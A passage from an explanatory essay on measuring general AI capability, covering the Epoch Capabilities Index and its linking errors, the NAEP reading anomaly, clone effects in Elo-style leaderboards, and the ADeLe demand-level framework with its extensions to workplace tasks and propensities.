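Epoch found that the first component captured about half the variance in its data. Models with high scores on a weaker second component were good at working as agents but worse at vision and advanced mathematics, while models with low scores had the opposite profile. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Epoch sees this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics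 as a by-product. The evidence is weak because the second component was barely larger than random data would produce.

A better test, which Epoch also suggests, would use tasks unlike anything the models had trained on. If one ability determines performance on all tasks, scores on these should still follow the general factor. But outsiders usually don't know what a model has trained on, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for it. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract the most attention, which could distort the choice of tasks.

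A general factor found across models this year may depend on developers continuing to pursue the same mix of skills. In that case, if they released specialised models for law, chemistry and coding instead, the correlations between benchmarks would fall and the factor would weaken, even though no existing model had changed.

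## Can one scale be carried across generations of models?

A scale of general ability would be most useful for comparing models released years apart, but no single test suits them all. The first GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, although GPT-2 was much better. The much later models o1 and o3 would probably both get almost everything right on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of working out what a pronoun refers to. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 benchmarks into one scale to compare models with no test in common.

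### Linking and its errors

Psychometricians use the term linking for placing different tests on one scale through items or test-takers that the tests share. Exam boards often link exams by repeating some of last year's questions in this year's exam. Benchmarks rarely share questions, but they can share test-takers, because a language model can take any number of benchmarks without getting tired or remembering the previous one.

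Suppose that scores on whole benchmarks follow Rasch's curve. A model from 2022 scores 73% on benchmark A and 12% on benchmark B. Its ability is 1 unit above A's difficulty and 2 units below B's, so B is 3 units harder than A. A model from 2024 scores 73% on B and 12% on C, so C is 3 units harder than B and 6 units harder than A. If a 2026 model then scores 50% on C, it is 6 units more able than a model that scored 50% on A. Testing these two models on the same benchmark would measure that gap poorly, because the 2026 model would get 99.8% on A and the other would get 0.2% on C.

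Every link has an error. If the errors are independent, their variances add up, so five links with a standard error of 2 points each give a chain with a standard error of

√(5 × 2²) = √20 ≈ 4.5 points

Twenty such links would give 8.9 points. Testing programmes also accumulate error when they equate many versions of an exam, which means linking them closely enough to make their scores interchangeable. Guo (2010) warns that this error can become too large to ignore relative to the standard error of measurement (*Accumulative Equating Error after a Chain of Linear Equatings*).

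Errors in the same direction are worse. If each of the five links is 2 points too high, the chain is 10 points too high. Such errors are likely with language models, because the answers to an old benchmark have had longer to leak into training data than the answers to a new one. Suppose leaked answers raise the 2022 model's score on A from 73% to 88%. The model now seems to be 2 units above A instead of 1, so B seems 4 units harder than A instead of 3. Every model placed on the scale through B looks a unit better than it is. If the same thing happens at each link, part of the apparent progress along the scale comes from leakage.

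A second chain of links reduces the random part of the error. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2011), in *Multiple Linking in Equating and Random Scale Drift*, studied multiple links with data from 44 administrations of the SAT and recommend them to slow scale drift. Averaging two independent chains, each with a standard error of 4.5 points, would reduce the standard error to 3.2 points, but it would not remove error from leakage that affects both chains.

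Evaluators could also shorten the chain by keeping the weights of old open models and testing them on new benchmarks. But one model can only link benchmarks of fairly similar difficulty. If only scores between 10% and 90% are informative, a model can link two benchmarks only if their difficulties are at most 4.4 units apart on Rasch's scale.

According to *Sources of Score Scale Inconsistency* (Dorans and Haberman, 2011), linking works best with large, representative samples, reliable tests with nearly identical properties, and "populations that hardly change over time". Language models and their benchmarks are very far from this ideal.

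### The reading anomaly

Even a link between two tests given two years apart can fail. The classic case comes from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tracks what American pupils know by testing samples of them. In the 1986 results, reading seemed to have declined substantially since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds and improved slightly among 13-year-olds. In *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) ruled out mistakes in sampling, scaling and quality control. They suspected that changes to the assessment might be responsible, but could not estimate the effect from their data.

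*NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports the findings of a panel of 15 experts appointed by the US Education Department. Most of the experts blamed the test. Pupils had taken it 22 days earlier in the year than in 1984 and had answered more background questions, which may have hurt weaker pupils. The panel also thought the 1984 results might have been too high, because stricter graduation requirements could have caused more students to drop out, raising the average of the 17-year-olds still at school.

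Jeanne Chall, a Harvard professor of education, dissented. She argued that the decline was real and reflected changes in teaching, such as a shift away from phonics, which teaches children to sound out words. The panel's chairman, Edward Haertel, replied that curricula do not change that fast.

NAEP tested pupils again in 1988 to find out. *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) reports that the analysis found only a slight decline from 1984 to 1986 and a full recovery by 1988. The large drop probably appeared because the 1986 test put the 1984 questions in a different context. But NAEP still did not fully understand the 1986 results and left them out of its report on long-term trends.

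Item response theory normally assumes that the chance of answering an item correctly depends only on ability and the item's own parameters, not on context. NAEP's *Context Effects*, part of its technical documentation, acknowledges that an item's position, the items around it and the time limit all matter in practice. These effects may be tolerable in a single survey but too large when measuring a small change between two surveys.

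The 1990 analysis concluded, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." The National Academies' *Setting New Standards* (2017) calls this a guiding rule for NAEP. The rule led to two separate programmes, whose history Kolen describes in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*. The main assessment is updated as teaching changes, while the long-term assessment uses the same booklets and procedures each time. Their results sometimes differ. In high-school writing, for example, the main assessment showed larger relative gains than the long-term assessment.

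Keeping the questions the same doesn't guarantee a constant measure either. Kolen mentions a question about acid rain that NAEP used from 1978 to 1988. It became easier, presumably because the news had covered acid rain rather than because pupils had become better at science.

Evaluators of language models change much more than the test date, since newer models often get different prompts, more tools or more time to reason. But while an older model is still available, an evaluator can give it the same questions under both the old and the new conditions. This is a better remedy than the one available to NAEP, which had to test separate "bridge samples" of pupils under the old conditions.

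### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The scale that Ho and colleagues built is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI updates as new results come in. Its equation is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

This is Birnbaum's curve applied to a whole benchmark instead of a single item. C is a model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α is the benchmark's discrimination. Ho and colleagues used total scores because answers to individual questions are unavailable for many benchmarks.

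Their data were 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or 19% of the possible combinations. They left out any model with fewer than four scores so that the remaining models would connect the benchmarks well. A program then searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the actual ones, with a small penalty for extreme values. The program did not use release dates, yet the estimated capability of the best models rose roughly in a straight line over time.

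As on Birnbaum's scale, the zero and the unit are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues fixed the zero by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and the unit by giving it a slope of 1. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 had 2.65. The public index instead sets these two models at 130 and 150, so one original unit equals about 24 points.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version, a Bayesian fit that replaced the earlier one in November 2026. It gives a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope instead of one best value. For each language model, Epoch AI publishes the average of the capability range, with an interval that has a 90% probability of containing the capability if the statistical model is right. Each benchmark has its own noise level. A language model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included.

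Slopes vary a good deal, even between benchmarks of equal difficulty. WeirdML, which tests unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model has to gain about 35 points on the index to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near 145 more sharply, while WeirdML remains informative over a wider range.

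The two anchor models' scores have no uncertainty only because every other model is measured relative to them. Suppose the fit underestimates the gap between the anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, by 10%. Epoch AI would still stretch the scale to make that gap 20 points, and a model that should have scored 170 would get about 172. The error grows with distance from the anchors, as it does along a chain of links. In Epoch AI's values from September 2026, the 90% interval was 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1, which scored almost the same as GPT-5. It was 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5, which scored 162, and 17.8 points wide for LLaMA-7B, which scored 96.

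### Does the index depend on its pool?

Epoch AI fits all the data together, so a new model or benchmark can change the scores of models that nobody has retested. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported index scores of 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. By September, they were 162.5 and 161.7. In mid-September, Epoch AI's Alexander Barry and a colleague put GPT-6 Astra at 166. On 11 November, a week after the change of method, *The Epoch Brief* gave it 169 and reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. New results for GPT-6 Astra may have contributed to its higher score.

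Changes of this size matter for deciding which model is ahead, but the values for older models have been fairly stable. The table shows some of the 2025 capabilities, converted to the public scale, next to the values from September 2026. Both sets predate the Bayesian version.

| Model | Ho and colleagues, converted | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 120.2 | 119.5 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.0 | 126.2 |
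| GPT-4.5 | 136.7 | 137.6 |
| o1-mini | 138.3 | 136.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 140.7 | 143.0 |
| o3 | 146.7 | 147.1 |

Apart from the anchors, Ho and colleagues list 15 models, and none of their scores changed by more than about 2.3 points between the two fits, though GPT-4.5 and o1-mini changed places. The scores are stable for a scale on which the best models gain about 14 points a year. This is not evidence of invariance, because the two fits share much of their data. A stricter test would fit the index separately to older and newer models.

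The newest benchmarks are the hardest to place on the scale. On a benchmark with a slope of 1 on the original scale, a score of 1% puts a model 4.6 units below the benchmark's difficulty, and a score of 2% puts it 3.9 units below. One more correct answer in a hundred changes that gap as much as a rise from 50% to 67% would. When all scores are low, a steep curve centered just above the best models also fits the data about as well as a shallow curve centered far above them. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for such benchmarks are probably too high. The estimates should improve as stronger models start to do well on these benchmarks, and the ability estimates of all the models that took them may then shift.

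Saturation causes the same problem at the top of a benchmark's range, because any benchmark becomes less informative as models approach the maximum score. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simplified version of the index. A score of 50% on FrontierMath's hardest tier implies an index value of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4. The exact figures depend on the simplifications.

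The index also depends on how researchers divide questions into benchmarks. Suppose a model's coding score implies a capability of 160 and its mathematics score implies 150. If both count equally, the index is 155. If someone then splits the coding benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, two scores imply 160 and one implies 150, so the index rises to about 157, although the model has answered the same questions. Ho and colleagues point out this flaw themselves and suggest using answers to individual questions instead. The Bayesian version probably has the same flaw, since it also treats each benchmark as one result.

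The mix of subjects can even change which model comes first. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index, but Claude Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on Epoch AI's separate index for software engineering. Adding enough coding benchmarks to the general index could reverse the two models' order.

### Are the intervals real?

Even if the index is stable and everyone agrees on the benchmarks, a rise from 130 to 140 may not represent the same gain in ability as a rise from 150 to 160. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that it doesn't, because the intervals come from the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI chose. Other curves may fit the scores equally well and give different intervals.

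In fact, the same curve is compatible with different intervals. Replace each capability C with c = exp(C) and each difficulty D with d = exp(D). The equation becomes

score = c^α / (c^α + d^α)

and every predicted score stays the same. Three models with capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 are equally far apart on the original scale. On the new one they have 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, so the second gap is almost three times the first. No benchmark result could show which scale is right.

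Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls the index linear and says that, in theory, a 10-point jump should be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. It also warns that other things people care about need not be linear in index points. When the index was launched, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling in the length of software tasks that models could complete. Treating equal gains as equally impressive seems a reasonable convention, but impressiveness has no defined unit, and nobody has measured it independently to check the claim.

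Many uses of the index don't require equal intervals. Rescaling the index changes neither the order of the models nor its predictions, such as a score of 72% on ARC-AGI for a model with an index value of 150. The critic of the index also found a correlation of about 0.97 between its values and the models' ranks, so a chart of ranks over time would look much like a chart of index values.

Claims about the speed of progress depend more on the choice of scale. Epoch AI finds that the top of the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the best models without extended reasoning. A different scale could turn a steady rise into a gradual acceleration, or the reverse, but it couldn't create or remove a sudden change in the rate as long as the conversion between the two scales is smooth. The lines on either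 side of the change might bend, but the ratio of the rates just before and just after it would stay the same.

The more serious objection is that new benchmarks could create a break. Developers design benchmarks to separate current models and those they expect soon. If real progress slows while each new benchmark separates models over a narrower range of ability, capability may still seem to rise steadily unless the fit fully captures the change in slope. Using the equation to distinguish this case from steady progress requires assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same shape apart from its position and slope.

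The critic found that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks, or about twice as steep without the penalty for extreme values. Many of the new benchmarks test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are especially good at. The index may therefore have tilted towards these skills just as models improved at them. The critic considers this evidence far from conclusive.

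Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures in April 2026 and found strong evidence of acceleration, apparently due to reasoning models, in all but WeirdML. It adds that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks where correct answers are harder to verify. The critic replies that the other three measures may agree because they shifted towards reasoning in the same way, which WeirdML could not do because it is a single benchmark.

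The founding paper's method is too unreliable to establish whether progress has accelerated. Using it, Ho and colleagues found that progress almost doubled in speed around April 2024, several months before the first reasoning models. But when they tested the method on simulated histories with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time. Better evidence would come from benchmarks that cover a wide range of difficulty and stay unchanged from well before 2024 to well after it. Epoch AI names the scarcity of such benchmarks as the main limit on its analysis.

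### Head-to-head ratings

Some leaderboards avoid benchmarks altogether. On LMArena, people compare answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. The leaderboard then needs a way to turn many such contests into ratings, and the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each language model a strength s, and the probability that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

This is the rescaled index equation with a slope of 1 and another model in place of the benchmark. Elo ratings put the strengths on a logarithmic scale. A model with a 400-point lead has 10 to 1 odds of winning, and a model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of the time.

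If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the ratings do not depend on which other models are in the pool. The odds that A beats B depend only on their strengths and equal s_A/s_B. If A beats B with odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C with odds of 3 to 1, A must beat C with odds of 6 to 1. Contests with C can make the comparison between A and B more precise, but on average they don't change it. Rasch found the same independence for test-takers and items. The strengths do depend on what voters ask and what they like, so a high rating is evidence that voters prefer a model's answers, which may have little to do with whether those answers are correct.

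The independence disappears when results are intransitive. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. This could happen if A writes better than B, B is more accurate than C, and C is better than A at following instructions. If every pair meets equally often, all three get the same rating, which wrongly predicts a 50% win rate for every pair.

Now a developer releases a near-copy of C, which performs exactly like C against A and B, and ties with C. This adds another opponent that B usually beats and A usually loses to. When all pairs compete again, B's rating is 35 Elo points above C's, and A's is 35 points below. The ratings now predict that B beats A 60% of the time, although A still beats B 70% of the time. With a very large number of copies, B would lead A by almost 300 points. Developers release many similar versions of their models, so this could distort a real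 leaderboard even if nobody intended it.

Voting theorists call the missing property independence of clones, which means that adding copies of a candidate should not affect how the others rank. One way to get it is to count each family of models once, but this requires knowing which models are related. Another is Nash averaging, which David Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in 2018. It treats the comparison as a game in which two players each choose a model, and the payoff is the log-odds that one player's model beats the other's. Each player's best strategy is to choose at random with certain probabilities. A model's rating is its average payoff against an opponent who plays this way.

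With A, B and C, each player chooses each model a third of the time, and all three have a rating of 0. When the copy of C is added, each player chooses either C or the copy a third of the time in total, and every rating remains 0.

A similar game, in which one player chooses the model and the other chooses the benchmark, could stop people from inflating a benchmark's weight by splitting it. But the second player would favour benchmarks on which models do badly, so a benchmark with a faulty answer key could end up with all the weight.

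Even a rating that doesn't change when copies of a model are added can depend on which distinct models exist. If only A and B are available, both players always choose A, and B is rated the equivalent of 147 Elo points below A. Once C is released, A and B have equal ratings, although neither has changed and A still beats B 70% of the time.

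## Can difficulty be judged from what a task demands?

Benchmark difficulties and head-to-head ratings are both calculated from models' results, so they depend on which models exist. The demand level of a task is how much of a given ability it requires, judged from the task itself and not from success rates. If researchers could determine demand levels, they could measure each model against the tasks without relying on the results of other models.

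### Items built from a theory

In 1973 the psychometrician Gerhard Fischer proposed calculating the difficulty of items from their features instead of estimating each one separately from test-takers' answers. In his linear logistic test model,

b = c + w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …

where the q's describe the item, the w's are the amounts that each feature adds to its difficulty, and c is a constant.

The American psychologist Susan Embretson went further and designed items from a theory of how people solve them. One example was the matrix puzzle, in which the test-taker finds the missing figure in a grid. Its difficulty depends largely on how many rules the test-taker must discover and keep in mind. Suppose that difficulty starts at −1.5, each rule adds 0.6, and overlapping figures add 0.9. A puzzle with three rules and overlapping figures then has a difficulty of 1.2, and one with four rules and separate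 figures has a difficulty of 0.9. The designer can calculate both values before anyone tries the puzzles.

The weights still come from test-takers. Overlapping figures are confusing to look at, but a language model that receives the puzzle as a written list of shapes doesn't have to untangle them. For such models the weight for overlap might be zero, which would give the first puzzle a difficulty of 0.3. Fischer's model therefore still depends on a population, but to estimate the weight of each feature rather than the difficulty of each item. This helps a lot, since a few dozen test-takers may be enough to estimate a handful of weights but not thousands of separate difficulties.

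### Measurement layouts

In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) try to measure one system using only that system's results. They draw a diagram, called a measurement layout, showing which abilities, biases and task features affect performance, and write a formula for each connection. A program then searches for the abilities that best explain the system's pattern of successes and failures.

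They tried this on the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which software agents look for a reward in a simulated 3D arena. The layout includes two abilities, navigation and vision. Distant rewards demand more navigation, and small ones demand more vision. For each ability, a logistic curve converts the difference between the agent's ability and the task's demand into a chance of success. The layout multiplies the two chances, because good navigation is no use to an agent that can't see the reward. Leaving aside noise and a preference for turning left or right, an agent that is 2 units above the navigation demand and level with the visual demand succeeds 0.88 × 0.50 = 44% of the time. A single failure doesn't show which ability was lacking, but if an agent finds large, distant rewards and misses small, near ones, the problem is probably its vision.

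Burden and colleagues applied the layout to 68 agents on 69 tasks without knowing anything about how the agents worked. Each agent's profile depends only on its own results, and its abilities are measured in the units of the tasks. But the scales have an upper limit, so an agent that succeeded 99% of the time was placed at the top of both, and a better one would have got the same estimate. The formulas also have to be right, and a single agent's overall score isn't enough to check them.

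### How ADeLe works

Questions for language models have no distances to measure, so Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, use written rubrics instead. They chose the abilities in advance rather than deriving them by factor analysis. As the ADeLe Team points out in a 2026 post, factor analysis finds only abilities that vary among the models tested, so it misses any ability that a whole generation of models has or lacks.

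The framework, called ADeLe (for "annotated demand levels"), has 18 rubrics. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two, atypicality and volume, measure what makes a task harder without requiring more ability. For example, a model that gets each of ten simple additions right 95% of the time gets all ten right only about 60% of the time, although ten additions require no more arithmetic skill than one. Each rubric describes six levels, from 0 (the task doesn't need the ability) to 5+, with three example tasks per level. A separate measure, unguessability, records how unlikely a lucky guess is.

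GPT-4o then reads each item with each rubric, reasons step by step and assigns a level. Zhou and colleagues did this for 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which produced 289,944 levels.

They then gave the items to 15 language models and plotted each model's success rate against the demand level, one rubric at a time. Because most items make several demands, an item at level 3 of logical reasoning counts towards that curve only if none of its other demands is above 3. For Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, about 3,800 items passed this filter for knowledge of the natural sciences. The model's ability is the level at which a logistic curve fitted to the results crosses 50%, which was 4.3. The model solved 62% of those items. Adding 500 copies of every level-5 item would lower that figure to below 40%, but would not change the success rate at each level or the ability.

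The final step is to compare abilities with demands. In the preprint's example, a model's four abilities are at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and an item's corresponding demands are at levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model exceeds three of the demands but is 2 levels short on the second, so Zhou and colleagues predict that it will fail and attribute the failure to the second ability.

That prediction assumes that the weakest ability decides the outcome. With logistic curves of slope 1, the four margins correspond to success rates of 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. Their average is 67%, which would predict success. In the supplement to the version published in *Nature*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) try three ways of averaging such rates on real results. The one that best separated successes from failures gives 57% for this example, if we leave out its term for guessing. So we can't tell from the demands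 alone whether the model will fail. We also need to know how abilities combine, and the evidence for that comes from the results of particular models.

### Predictions on new benchmarks

For their main predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of the 15 models, which learned how to combine the 18 demand levels and unguessability and used no other information. The table compares these predictors with two that use the text of the question and with a version that uses only three of the features. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen item the model solved gets a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen item it failed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The figures are averaged across models, with more weight given to the more accurate ones.

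| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All demand levels and unguessability | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Llama model trained on the question text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Numerical codes for the question's words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The demand levels do no better than the trained Llama model on familiar tasks, but they do clearly better on new benchmarks, as we would expect if they describe something that different benchmarks share. A fair part of their success comes from the three features in the last row, which are not abilities in the usual sense.

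The advantage on new benchmarks almost disappears for the most accurate model, OpenAI's o1 (0.710 against 0.704). Zhou and colleagues think the collection has too few very hard items to challenge such models. This seems likely, since o1 solved 84% of the collection.

Each predictor in these tests was trained on thousands of the same model's answers to other items, so only the benchmark was new. The results are therefore good evidence that demand levels carry over from one benchmark to another, but much weaker evidence that the levels will apply to a model trained by a new method. Forecasts registered before a model's release would test that more directly.

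### Whose difficulty is it?

Zhou and colleagues say that their demand and ability levels "are not specific to any population of systems and benchmarks". This is largely true of the ability levels with respect to other language models. Llama's 4.3 came from its own answers, so it wouldn't change if new models were released. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index could change, as could scores on any other scale that estimates difficulty from models' results.

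The levels do refer to a population of people, however. An item's level is meant to be the smallest l for which a random group of 10ˡ people has a 95% chance of including someone who can solve it. (The preprint has "highest", which must be a slip, since a larger group is more likely to include a solver.) At level 3 the group has 1,000 people, so about 3 people in 1,000 should be able to solve the item. Nobody checked this by testing the items on people. For the knowledge scales, the researchers matched levels to stages of education, from elementary school to graduate study, and looked at how many people reach each stage. They then extended the pattern to the other scales as a rule of thumb.

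Using people as the reference makes sense for tracking progress, since they change far more slowly than language models do. But it matters which people. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, a group that includes several of ADeLe's creators, state that the framework "lacks global norming" and try to supply it. They take school and cognitive tests with known human results, describe to a language model who took them, and ask it what share of the world's population would succeed. If that share is p, the item's level is

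L = −log_B(p)

where the base B is the factor by which the number of successful people falls at each level. An item that 1% of people can solve is at level 2 if B is 10, but at level 4.2 if B is 3. Unless each scale's base is known, a 4 in reasoning and a 4 in knowledge may represent very different achievements.

Romero and colleagues checked the method by predicting a whole sample's results from a subgroup's, and report low errors for the best version of the method. The check is sensible, but everyone in those samples had taken a test. Most of the world's adults have not taken anything similar for years, if ever, and for them the scale relies on what a language model has learned about people.

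A task that is rare for people can also be ordinary for a language model. Few people remember the boiling points of obscure compounds, but a large model's training data may include several tables of them. The rubric for natural science would rate such a question at a high level, so a model that answered it would be assigned a high ability. That rating is fair relative to people, but it is a poor guide to which questions will be hard for the model unless the order of difficulty is roughly the same for both.

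### What the items and the curves add

Ability estimates also depend on which items the battery contains. Suppose one battery's level-4 chemistry questions need little reasoning, while another's also need level-4 reasoning. Both sets pass the filter for the chemistry curve, but a model that reasons poorly will do worse on the second and appear to know less chemistry. The *Nature* supplement acknowledges that the method depends on which demands occur together in the battery. The choice of items also depended on how existing models performed, because the researchers accepted only benchmarks on which systems of about GPT-4's level scored below 75%.

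The fitted curves also depend on a strong assumption. The researchers add an imaginary data point with a success rate of zero at level 20 and give it half of the total weight, which guarantees that every curve eventually falls. The method therefore produces a spatial ability for every model, although spatial reasoning was the one scale on which success did not tend to fall as demand rose, even among items where that demand was the highest.

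Abilities above 5 are extrapolations. Suppose a model solves 90% of the items at level 3 and 80% at level 5. A logistic curve through those two points reaches 50% at level 8.4. With 82% at level 5, the curve would reach 50% at level 9.5, so two percentage points change the estimated ability by about one level. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics to divide the items now at 5+ into levels from 5 to 10+, which would help if enough such items exist.

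They also describe the levels as a ratio scale, like length, on which doubling the demand halves the log-odds of success. The curves they fit do not have this property. For a model with an ability of 4 and a slope of 1, the log-odds are 3 at level 1, 2 at level 2 and 0 at level 4. It is safer to treat the levels as ordered, with spacing set by convention.

The choice of the 18 scales is also a convention. The ADeLe Team thinks it matters little, as long as researchers use predictive models to select the dimensions relevant to a given model. One result gives this some support: six features predicted success on new benchmarks almost as well as all 19 (0.74 against 0.75). But the researchers picked those six because they worked best for these 15 models, and the ranking of features differs between model families. Volume is among the ten most useful features for the OpenAI and Llama models but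 not for DeepSeek's. Selecting scales in this way makes the measurement depend on the population of models again.

### Replacing the annotator

ADeLe needs a language model to apply its rubrics, and that model will eventually be replaced. To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the preprint's authors rated 50 items per rubric, with three raters per item, and resolved their larger disagreements through discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 across the 18 scales and was never below 0.75, on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. It is fairly easy to score high on this index, because it compares the variance of the ratings with that of random ratings. On a six-level scale, two raters who always differed by exactly one level would still score 0.83, even though by the scales' rule of thumb one level is a tenfold difference in how many people can solve the item.

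GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested, and its successes were the easiest to predict. The annotations are probably not the reason, because this was also true for the two predictors that used only the question text.

Suppose a new annotator rates every item half a level higher than GPT-4o did. If researchers use it to re-annotate the whole battery, all abilities rise by half a level and the predictions stay the same. If they keep the old abilities and use the new annotator only for new items, a model with a true 50% chance of success is predicted to have a 38% chance. The *Nature* supplement includes ratings by two other annotators, DeepSeek-V3 and a small Llama model. Good predictions from another annotator's ratings would show that the ratings are useful, but not that its level 4 is the same as GPT-4o's.

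*Scales++* (2025), which uses the rubrics to choose small subsets of benchmarks, also relies on GPT-4o. An annotator with published weights would be better for a lasting scale, because anyone could run the same version years later. Old and new annotators could also rate a common set of items to link their scales, though this would introduce the usual linking errors.

### Workplace tasks

Two annotators can give quite different ratings to the same items. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, August 2026) matches the abilities of AI systems to the needs of jobs, as described by 410 employees. It follows ADeLe's method with 18 rubrics of its own, and GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Flash both rated each of about 19,500 items. Their ratings were practically unrelated on two abilities, attention and prospective memory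 (remembering to do something later), so the researchers dropped both. On the other 16, the correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.81. GPT-4o tended to give higher ratings for cognitive flexibility and Gemini for factual memory. The researchers averaged the two models' ratings.

Many of the 16 abilities were needed for the same items, which left too little information to tell them apart. The researchers therefore merged them into eight groups. No item reaches level 5 in any group, and few reach level 4. Averaging probably explains some of this, because to reach level 5 an item now needs close to the top rating from both annotators on every ability in the group. The existing benchmarks also contain few very demanding items. Every item requires language, for example, but 97% are at level 1 or 2, so the battery can hardly distinguish good language ability from excellent.

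The study also found a problem that more items would not solve. In its statistical model, the log-odds of success are an intercept plus a combination of the margins between abilities and demands. Raising all of a system's abilities by 1 and lowering its intercept by 1 changes none of the predictions, so the answers can't show which version is right. Prunty and colleagues simulated 20 agents with known abilities to see how much this matters. The correlation between the agents' true and estimated overall levels was 0.12 when each agent had its own intercept and 0.98 when all agents shared one. The estimates of relative strengths and weaknesses within each agent were equally accurate in both cases, with a correlation of 0.92.

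This model can recover what a system is better and worse at from that system's answers alone, but not how able it is overall. Prunty and colleagues solve this by estimating a common intercept for the six systems they test, so each system's level depends partly on the other five. Researchers could avoid this dependence by fixing the intercept by convention, as ADeLe in effect does by defining ability as the point of 50% success. But a system that often fails for an unrelated reason, such as ignoring the required answer format, will then look less able on every scale.

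Prunty and colleagues are also more cautious than Zhou and colleagues about what the levels mean. They wrote the rubrics with human proportions in mind, but they do not claim that the levels match those proportions, or that a 4 on one ability equals a 4 on another. Their levels therefore do not depend on an unverified population of people, but they also cannot show how a system compares with people.

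### Too little or too much

More ability never hurts on these scales, but that isn't true of tendencies such as caution. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, extend the method to propensities, a model's systematic tendencies to behave in particular ways. Each item has an ideal band, from b₁ to b₂, and the chance of success for a model with propensity θ is

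P = A × σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ))

where σ is the logistic function, a sets how steep the edges are and A makes the peak equal to 1. If b₂ is infinitely high, so that a model can't have too much of the propensity, this becomes Birnbaum's curve again.

One of their items offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. A reckless model may choose the third, and an overcautious model may choose the first. On a scale of risk aversion from −3 to 3, the researchers put the ideal band between −3 and 1. With a basic slope of 1 and their adjustment for the width of the band, a model at −1 is certain to succeed, a model at either edge of the band has about a 54% chance, and a model at 3 has a 4% chance.

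GPT-4.1 assigned the bands for four propensities: risk aversion, extraversion, a preference for red over blue, and a readiness to answer without knowing. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested six model families that they had deliberately pushed toward or away from these propensities. They found that a propensity estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and that propensities and capabilities together predicted success better than either alone. The predictions could be weaker for models in ordinary use, which probably differ less from one another.

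Unlike personality questionnaires, this approach gives risk aversion a zero that does not depend on any group's average. A model is neutral if it chooses by expected value. A neutral level of extraversion is less obvious, and the zero depends on what the rubric's writers mean by the word and how the model that applies the rubric uses it.

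## Can difficulty be computed before anyone has solved the task?

A rubric needs a rater, and its levels are usually defined by reference to people or existing models. A more mathematical approach is to derive difficulty from the answer. If a task is to find a hidden rule, the task's author knows the rule and can calculate how long a blind search for it would take, even if no person or model has ever solved the task.

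### Program length and running time

The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that prints it. A million repetitions of "ab" have a low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. A million random letters have a high complexity, because no program does much better than listing them. In symbols,

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

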